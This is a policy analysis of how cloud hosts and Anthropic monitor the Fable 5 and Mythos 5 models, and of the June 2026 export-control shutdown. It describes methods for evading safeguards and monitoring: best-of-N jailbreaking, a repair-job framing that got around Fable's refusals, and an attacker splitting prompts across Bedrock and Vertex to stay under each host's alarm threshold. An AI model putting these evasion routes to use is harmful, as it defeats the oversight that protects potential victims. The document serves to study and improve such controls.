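The Pentagon tried to use the hosts against Anthropic, but a developer can also put pressure on its hosts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required every cloud that sold them to store customers' prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. Amazon had promised Bedrock customers that model developers would never see that text, but it dropped the promise for these models on launch day. By September, it had found a way to restore it.

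### The terms at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic calls both Mythos-class. Fable has extra safeguards that pass harmful requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Covered Models*, an Anthropic support page from June, states that the company's rules for such models "follow the model" onto every platform, including other companies' clouds.

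AWS told customers in its launch post that they had to opt in before using Fable 5, and that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic also required human review. At first the Bedrock website had no button for opting in, so an administrator had to send a command, which made it hard to agree by accident. AWS blocked requests to Fable 5 from accounts set to zero data retention, which means that nobody stores the customer's text.

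According to InfoQ (2026), a publication for software developers, companies had used the old guarantee to get Bedrock through procurement, legal review and security questionnaires, and a company that opted in might have to repeat all three. The change did not affect older models, so Anthropic received no Opus 4.8 traffic even from accounts that had opted in.

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, also sells access to Claude through its coding assistant, Copilot. It left Fable 5 off by default for business customers and treated an administrator turning it on as acknowledgement that Anthropic would keep the data (GitHub, 2026). In July GitHub announced that most new models would soon be on by default, but made an exception for Fable 5, which its data retention agreement did not cover (GitHub, *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2026).

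Microsoft began selling Fable 5 in Foundry on launch day, but news reports a day later said that it had limited its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the data retention terms. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relays those reports, adds that Anthropic could keep some text for up to two years.

All three hosts accepted the condition anyway. A host that refused would have gone without one of the strongest models on the market while its two rivals sold it. Competition among hosts, which weakens their threats to delist a model, also strengthens a developer's threat to withhold one.

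### Why one exchange is not enough

Anthropic's safety software already checks each request as it arrives, but the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its clearest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. Software that discards each prompt after checking it may block 299 of these, but it cannot detect that they are variations of the same request.

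Other misuse consists of requests that look harmless one at a time. A spy might ask for a scan of a network in one session, a copy of a login page in another and an email to an accountant in a third. Security testers ask for all of these legitimately, so finding evidence of misuse requires looking at the requests together.

Stolen accounts pose a similar problem, as Microsoft found with Storm-2139. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, reports that some attempted misuse of AI models involved credentials stolen from business customers. If someone suddenly uses an insurer's API key to write attack code, the change from the key's earlier use is suspicious, but a monitoring system can detect it only with records of that earlier use.

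This argument shows that something has to persist between requests, but not that Anthropic must hold it as readable text. Google may turn prompts to one of its own frontier models into "anonymized shingles", small fragments that it can compare for patterns. OpenAI has tested Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow signal. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the prompts can stay on the customer's machines, or OpenAI can store them encrypted with keys the customer controls.

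One advantage of readable text is that if Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak on day 20, someone with the full record can search for earlier uses of it. Fragments or counts help only if they happened to capture the right feature. The 30-day limit weakens this advantage against patient attackers, because the record never contains all of a six-month campaign at once.

### How the hosts' terms differ

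AWS soon stopped sending the text to Anthropic. By the time Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, customers had to choose a different setting, under which AWS keeps the text and its own employees review it. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of AWS's launch text, describes the change. AWS now labels the old setting "legacy" and says that choosing it no longer causes any sharing. AWS still conducts the review, which it says the developer requires.

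AWS's documentation does not explain the change, though customers' objections may be the reason. The result is an unusual arrangement in which Anthropic requires the traffic to be monitored and AWS does the monitoring, but Anthropic cannot check how well AWS does it.

Google had prepared its own contract before Fable 5 was released. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 27 May, allows Google to store prompts and answers for up to 60 days, outside the customer's account, and to combine data while looking for abuse. Google's technical documentation gives the actual period as up to 30 days, which Google could double under the contract without asking customers again. Customers cannot protect these logs with their own encryption keys.

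The addendum overrides a customer's earlier choices about monitoring. A large company whose contract exempts its use of Google's own models from human review therefore appears to lose that protection when it uses Fable. An administrator must accept the addendum for each project. Resellers must impose the same obligations on their customers and let Google enforce them directly. Otherwise, an attacker might avoid the obligations by buying access through a reseller.

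Google's and Anthropic's accounts of where the data goes are hard to reconcile. Google tells customers in its documentation that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic stated in October that retained data "stays in GCP", Google's cloud. The two accounts could both be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs inside Google's cloud. In August, Google Cloud mentioned only its own investigative tools, but by November its documentation also included tools run by "Model Providers". These documents do not make clear whether anyone at Anthropic might see a prompt.

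In Foundry, Anthropic runs Fable on its own infrastructure, so it stores and reviews the text itself. A customer with zero data retention has to open a separate Azure subscription to use the model. The customers who object to this had concerns even about Anthropic's weaker models. InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry, partly because flagged text could leave Azure for review by Anthropic. In April, a customer who had already read Microsoft's documentation asked on its support forum whether Anthropic's policy or a commercial agreement between the two companies governed retention (Meyer, 2026, in *Clarification Need*).

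| Route to Fable | Who stores the text | Who reviews it | Who may suspend | Who contacts the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS | AWS, by email |
| Vertex AI | Google, up to 30 days (60 allowed) | Google's staff; automated tools from Google and Anthropic | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, 30 days | Anthropic | Microsoft at the login, Anthropic behind it | Not stated |
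| GitHub Copilot | Anthropic, 30 days | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated |

The last column matters most to a customer whose key has been stolen. AWS and Google each describe how they would ask a customer about suspicious use. For Foundry, neither Microsoft's launch announcements nor Anthropic's retention page specifies which company would do this. Anthropic would see the evidence, while Microsoft would have the customer's billing details. Copilot involves a third company, GitHub, which manages the customer's account.

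When Anthropic reviews the text itself, it limits who can read it. By default, none of its employees can open retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. These are sensible protections against employees snooping, but they did not help a bank whose rules forbade any outsider from reading the text.

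### What large customers won

On 1 September Anthropic offered such customers a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, and any warning goes to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the text. The company designed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators regard as important to the global financial system.

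Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, called this a reversal after pushback from enterprises. Enterprises did push back, but the headline overstates the change, because customers outside the programme still have to accept retention and those inside it have zero retention only as a temporary exemption. AWS says the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, after which it will again keep all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. GitHub (2026) set the same deadline for Copilot, where customers learn from their account team whether they qualify.

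By Anthropic's own reasoning, the exemption leaves a gap in monitoring. Anthropic had cited the theft of business customers' credentials as a reason for storing traffic, yet for about four months nobody stores the traffic of some of its largest customers. The risk may be acceptable, because these customers have strong security teams and are unlikely to be planning attacks themselves. Anthropic accepted it to keep selling to companies that would otherwise not have bought the model.

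Under the permanent system, a company that joins must now provide the staff to handle alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank will probably want to do so, because an alert may reveal a thief or a dishonest employee. The arrangement works badly if the company itself is misusing the model, because it will receive the warning about its own conduct. Anthropic's announcement does not describe what happens if a customer ignores an alert.

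Hosts do less in this design than they did in June. They supply the storage and charge for it, Anthropic runs the detection, and the customer investigates. Anthropic also has a say over who may join, and the hosts cannot waive its conditions on their own. AWS decides on requests for zero retention "in coordination with the model provider", and Google requires the developer's approval. This is the clearest sign of Anthropic's leverage, because a host normally decides who is exempt from its own monitoring.

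### Who may use Mythos

Mythos 5 lacks Fable's extra restrictions, so Anthropic controls it mainly by choosing who can use it. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving trusted organisations access to Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in their own software. Microsoft said Mythos 5 was intended for "internal, defensive use" by a small set of users, including Glasswing participants. AWS offered it as a limited preview and mentioned uses in drug design and biodefence screening as well as cybersecurity.

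Anthropic approved the partners and told interested customers to contact its account team. The hosts then supplied the model to the organisations Anthropic had accepted. In their June announcements the companies called these organisations "trusted", "vetted" and "select", but did not say what an applicant had to prove or how it could appeal against a refusal. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were Glasswing partners, so they were customers of the programme as well as sellers of the model.

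The US government then began to control access as well. Three days after launch, an export-control order led Anthropic to suspend both models. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations that the government approved on 26 June. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend access to other American and foreign partners.

Vetting works for Mythos because there are few users and each has a strong reason to cooperate. Mythos still needs monitoring because an attacker may steal a vetted organisation's key, and Anthropic applied its retention rule to Mythos 5 too. Anyone with a cloud account can buy Fable, so Anthropic has to rely mostly on monitoring for that model.

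### OpenAI's lighter conditions on Bedrock

AWS monitors OpenAI's models less strictly. For most of them, it keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and it says the later analysis is automated. Eligible customers can ask AWS to retain nothing. In November AWS listed only the Fable models as requiring human review, so OpenAI had evidently not imposed that condition.

This is less intrusive, because most customers' ordinary work leaves no record. It should also catch cruder best-of-N attacks, in which many of the variations look harmful enough to flag. But it would miss a campaign made up of requests that each look harmless, since AWS would discard each one before anyone could connect it to the others.

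Vertex AI keeps a fuller record of how customers use OpenAI's strongest models, because Google added those models to its "Advanced AI" list between August and November. Google's documentation does not indicate whether OpenAI asked for this. An attacker who read both hosts' terms would have a reason to use GPT Astra on Bedrock instead.

### How far such controls can be trusted

The broadest assessment of controls of this kind is *Beyond Training* (2026), by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester. It rates 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use, grouped into monitoring what people do with a model, verifying claims about it, and enforcing limits. The ratings run from 1, for a mechanism whose underlying technology a major provider already uses, to 4, for an idea that exists only in academic work.

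Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms have a rating of 1, which means that commercial technology for them is in production. The rating doesn't measure whether the parts form a reliable system of oversight. AWS's logs, for example, would count as working technology whether or not anyone read them carefully.

Ansari then considered how well the mechanisms would work against opponents at three levels of capability in each of four roles: the developer that trains the model, the deployer that runs it for others, the user, and whoever modifies it. The mechanisms work against users of low or medium capability if the deployer cooperates. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Such a deployer could lie about which model it was running or falsify evidence that it was following the rules.

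AWS is the deployer on Bedrock and has strong commercial reasons to cooperate. Anthropic's conditions depend on this cooperation because Anthropic cannot inspect AWS's machines. If a government took control of a cloud host, or secretly ordered it to exempt a customer from monitoring, Anthropic might never find out. In Foundry, Anthropic runs Fable itself, so it would still have its own logs. Platform monitoring does not cover open-weight models run on private hardware.

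When the developer and the deployer are different companies, two sets of rules also apply to each request. A customer using Fable on Vertex AI must comply with both Google's acceptable use policy and Anthropic's commercial terms, and so must follow the stricter rule where they differ.

Ansari's ratings are one person's judgement, based largely on evidence from four vendors. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and being one step more pessimistic on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.74, which falls to 0.53 if near misses count as complete disagreements. With only seven mechanisms, neither number means much. The figure of 15 could easily be off by one or two, but the conclusion about states is less sensitive to individual ratings because it rests on the deployer's control of the machines.

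### A pattern split between two clouds

Suppose an attacker wants Fable to write code that breaks into a hospital's network. She opens one account on Bedrock and another on Vertex AI, under different names, and sends 200 variations of the same prompt to each over three weeks. If each host's software raises an alarm when it finds 300 near-identical prompts, neither host catches her, though a single host receiving all 400 would.

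Whether anyone else could catch her depends on which terms apply.

| Arrangement | Who can see the Bedrock half | Who can see the Vertex AI half | Who can see all 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with Anthropic on both clouds, as first required | AWS and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Terms in November 2026 | AWS | Google, and perhaps Anthropic's software | Nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on both clouds | The customer and Anthropic's software | The customer and Anthropic's software | The customer, and perhaps Anthropic's software |

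Under the original terms, Anthropic could have matched the prompts by their wording despite the different account names. Under the November terms, it can see at most the 200 prompts on Vertex AI. The change reassured Bedrock's customers, but it also means that no company can now see the whole pattern, which only Anthropic could have seen before.

In the last row, the attacker has instead stolen keys from a bank that uses both clouds. The bank's own storage would hold all 400 prompts, and its security team could find the pattern by examining the two sets of logs together. Anthropic runs the detection on both clouds, but it is unclear from its announcement whether its software would compare activity across them.

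One host's warning may also never reach Anthropic or the other hosts. If the attacker sends another 100 prompts through Bedrock, she triggers AWS's alarm. AWS then emails the address on the account, which belongs to the attacker. It may suspend her, but its published terms don't mention telling Anthropic or Google. She can continue on Vertex AI, where Google has counted only 200 prompts and has no reason to investigate.

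Even AWS's records may lack part of the evidence. When Fable's safeguards reject a request, the customer can have Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answer it instead. Under AWS's June terms, Opus 4.8's rules applied to that answer, so AWS neither kept it nor shared it. An investigator could see the attacker's dangerous request, but not Opus 4.8's answer.

The hosts could close much of this gap without exchanging readable prompts. For training runs, Egan and Heim propose that rival clouds find matching entries in their lists without revealing the rest. The same method could work for fingerprints of flagged prompts. The hosts would have to include borderline prompts as well as those that had triggered an alarm, or the attacker's two sets of 200 would be left out of the comparison. Anthropic is the natural company to run the comparison because it supplies the model to both hosts and could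 make participation a condition of sale, as it did with retention.

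## The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon's report

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred it from letting foreigners use them without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The episode began when Amazon, which offered both models on its cloud platform, Bedrock, and was one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers could get past Fable's safeguards.

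### From release to shutdown

Anthropic and AWS announced the order and the shutdown publicly, but the calls that came before are harder to reconstruct. The fullest accounts are Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Both rely mostly on unnamed people close to one side or the other.

| Date and US Eastern time | Event | Basis |
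|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models, and Bedrock offers Fable the same day | Public statements |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials about the jailbreak | Unnamed sources |
| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | At least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to act | Unnamed source close to Anthropic |
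| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter | Public statement |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Public statement |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable | News reports |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Public statement |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Public statements |
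| 1 July | Fable returns | Public statements |

In Herrera and Nolan's account, which cites two people familiar with Amazon, the warning reached the government almost by accident. Amazon had already notified Anthropic when Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models worried him. Axios' sources describe a more deliberate warning, saying Amazon called officials that night to share its report.

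It is also unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, though that may not have meant asking it to break the safeguards. Amazon said only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks". The answer determines whether Amazon was helping the government test a supplier's product or reporting that supplier on its own initiative.

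Even less is known about the other companies that called. They may have found their own jailbreaks or passed on concern about Amazon's. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had shared one potential jailbreak with the government.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the US, could use either model. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

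To comply without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request. The identity checks that Commerce proposed for cloud customers in 2024 would have shown a host which accounts had foreign owners, but not the nationality of each user. The letter also covered foreign employees of American companies, such as a French engineer on a work visa at an insurer. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might also have to control access through internal tools and automated agents.

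### What Amazon found

The most detailed outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave several Claude models code containing security flaws, some already public and others planted by the researchers. Fable refused to search the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the task as a repair job. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

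Moussouris thinks this should never have triggered an export control. Defenders need to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and she argued that removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at defence. She is well qualified to judge, having created the Pentagon's first programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Other security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. By her account they had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what Amazon found.

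Anthropic later repeated the tests on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. If that is right, attackers lost nothing useful when Fable went offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also judged that "by all accounts" the reported abilities were not cutting-edge.

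The retests cannot show whether the same approach would have worked on flaws that only Mythos can find, because they repeated the Amazon researchers' tests on flaws that weaker models could also find. This is a concern because Fable is the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic responds that it deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block a wide band of probably harmless work. A minor jailbreak gets into this "safety margin" without reaching the dangerous requests beyond it. Anthropic also said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Both points make the reassuring interpretation more likely, but a direct test on harder flaws would have been better evidence.

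### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X the next day, writing that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes Sacks's complaint that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an unnamed official says Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway.

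That last charge is true but proves little. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Anthropic's launch documents described a jailbreak that British government testers had developed within hours. If knowing about such weaknesses makes a release reckless, no developer could responsibly release a frontier model.

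A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. The two sides also disagree about the hours before the letter. One official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source close to Anthropic said that before the 1 p.m. demand, the government had given no sign that it saw a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations did not describe the problem as a national security threat.

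Much of the dispute comes from treating "fix" and "withdraw" as one demand. Before the letter arrived, Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable, keeping the model online while Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Whether it refused to fix the problem is disputed. It needed more than two weeks to produce safeguards the government would accept and could hardly have done so in 90 minutes, so the deadline was in practice a demand to take the models down. When Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

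Amazon's report may also have been more the trigger for the controls than the underlying reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any link. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly ended a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked.

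Albergotti, citing one unnamed person, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the clearest explanation on the record five weeks after the letter. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He declined to confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not say whether it finished them before Lutnick sent the letter.

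### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

The administration also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had signed ten days before the letter. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not support that complaint well.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The NSA's director would decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

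Anthropic released Fable one week into those 60 days. The scheme was voluntary and agencies had until 1 August to design it, so Anthropic could hardly have broken its rules, though officials may have felt that the company ignored the spirit of the order. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval for the release. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection, which is weaker than approval.

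Lutnick relied on older export laws, so his letter did not formally contradict the order's statement about licences. But it put pressure on developers to follow the order's voluntary path. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime". By early July OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 and discussing its release with the government daily, according to one unnamed source.

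The order never mentions cloud providers, though a provider could take part as a member of the "AI industry" or as a trusted partner. The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. Its job was to coordinate the search for flaws in ordinary programs and the distribution of patches, not to receive reports that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. Amazon therefore had no obvious place under the order to report the weakness it found in Fable.

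### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. As Just Security explains, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Three days after the shutdown, when the letter was still secret, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights fit this rule well, but customers never receive them, and Rozenshtein doubted that using a model remotely counted as an export. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because existing law did not clearly cover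 remote use.

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and it looked weaker than expected. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted access for nearly all foreigners. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The government might argue that giving access to a model transfers the technology, since a rival could distil the model from its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because export officials have said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

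Whether remote access is an export matters to hosts because their model platforms sell remote access. If courts decided that it is not an export, Commerce could not use the same theory against AWS or Google either. Other agencies had little chance to object. Kessler confirmed that there was no interagency review and said the law did not require one, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications.

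### Where enforcement happened

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to act, but only AWS could switch off the copies on Bedrock. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) gives its time as 01:26 UTC, about four hours after Anthropic received the letter.

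The order thus went from the government to Anthropic, and from Anthropic to AWS. The letter probably did not bind AWS directly, because this kind of notice applies only to the company that receives it. If AWS had refused, Anthropic might have faced penalties over a copy of its model that it could not switch off. Anthropic did not face this risk on Microsoft Foundry, where it ran Fable itself.

An order to the cloud platforms alone would probably have failed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have removed Fable just as quickly, but Anthropic also sold it through its own apps and API, and customers could have switched to those the same evening. An attacker would have had a strong reason to switch, while a bank that could buy AI only through its approved cloud would have lost access. The three companies' legal departments would also have had to interpret the order, as they did with the Pentagon's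 ban on Anthropic, and they might have reached different conclusions.

Commerce could have gone further and told cloud providers to stop renting Anthropic the computers it used to run Fable, which might have ended direct sales as well. But a provider renting out processors cannot easily tell which model is running on them, so it might have had to cut off older Claude models too.

Fable became unavailable worldwide within five hours of the letter because only Anthropic and a few hosts held working copies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This seems right for weights that anyone can download, but not for a hosted model like Fable.

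Amazon contributed information, and little of it seems to have depended on Amazon's role as a host. Any Fable customer could have made the same kind of request, though few others could have described the result to the Treasury secretary that day. Monitoring other customers' traffic is not known to have played a part.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. The first breakthrough came in late June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

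For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. A persistent attacker would eventually get through, but Anthropic says the answers the classifier misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, which partly supports Moussouris's prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defenders.

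The two sides describe CAISI's opinion differently. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An unnamed US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes insufficient and made it do more. The accounts are compatible, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap, but both are second-hand reports of what CAISI thought.

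Lutnick announced on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" fits awkwardly with an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Anthropic restored Fable on its own services on 1 July and promised to bring it back to cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". A tester at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod was using it on Bedrock by 2:50 a.m. Washington time that day, according to the company's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*.

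Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the fixes for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

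Much of this resembles the voluntary framework in the June order, which Anthropic accepted after the government showed it could shut down a model. None of the four requires a host to do anything. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are involved in a separate project on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

### Rating a jailbreak before acting on it

Anthropic began drafting the scale with the three hosts and other partners in Project Glasswing. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it had published an early version by 3 July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Anthropic modeled the scale on the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws. At the same time, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks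 of Fable.

The draft has five levels, from informational (0) to critical (4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can discover it. The sum gives a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other three scores.

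This last rule would probably have decided Amazon's case. The technique was easy to discover, but Anthropic's retests imply that it gave attackers nothing new, so the finding would have scored 0. An assessor who worried about what the technique might enable on harder problems could have given a higher score. Both sides could still have disagreed under the scale, but they would have been disagreeing about a question they could test.

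A jailbreak's severity can also change with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. Today the same output would score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, a jailbreak of Fable becomes less serious as other companies' models match its abilities.

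A severity scale is of little use unless someone applies it before the government acts. CNAS proposed a standing procedure in which CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce the attack, try it on other developers' models and rate its severity before choosing a response. Responses could range from a simple patch to identity checks or a complete shutdown.

Anthropic published its comparison with other models 18 days after the June shutdown. Under the CNAS procedure, the government's own testers would have made that comparison before any shutdown. If they had got the same result, the natural response would have been to set a deadline for a patch. Amazon would also have had an office to contact, instead of depending on whom its chief executive happened to be talking to.

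The procedure would have needed a fast route for emergencies, since weeks of testing would be too slow for a truly dangerous jailbreak. It would also have needed to specify how long hosts should wait between telling a developer and telling the government. A president could still have ignored the rating, but officials would then have had to explain why they were overruling their own testers, which nobody had to do in June.

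### Foreign customers cut off without warning

AWS had launched Fable in northern Virginia and Stockholm (Yun, 2026). Many European customers choose local data centres to keep their data under European rules, but this did not protect their access to Fable on 12 June, when AWS revoked it everywhere, including Sweden. Switching to Google or Microsoft would not have helped, because the model became unavailable on every host at once.

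Politicians in allied countries reacted quickly. Nolan reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed his own country for putting regulation ahead of building AI.

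Five days after the shutdown, Amodei and Trump were in the same room at the G7 summit in France, where Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules. The controls undercut the administration's trade policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a programme that Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American computers, tools and models. A government considering such a package now had reason to ask whether Washington could switch off the models in it.

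Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but the 26 June approval for Mythos covered only American organisations. On 3 July, Axios reported that it was uncertain when allied countries would get Anthropic's models. Foreign members of Glasswing had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, so a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks also interrupted some allies' defensive work.

Allies have no easy way to avoid another shutdown. They would still be exposed to the same kind of letter if they bought from a different American developer or rented an American company's data centre in Europe. A British hospital that wanted a model Washington could not switch off would need an open-weight one running on computers outside American control. In June 2026 that would have meant accepting a less capable model than Fable.

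## Kimi K3: American clouds and a model accused of copying

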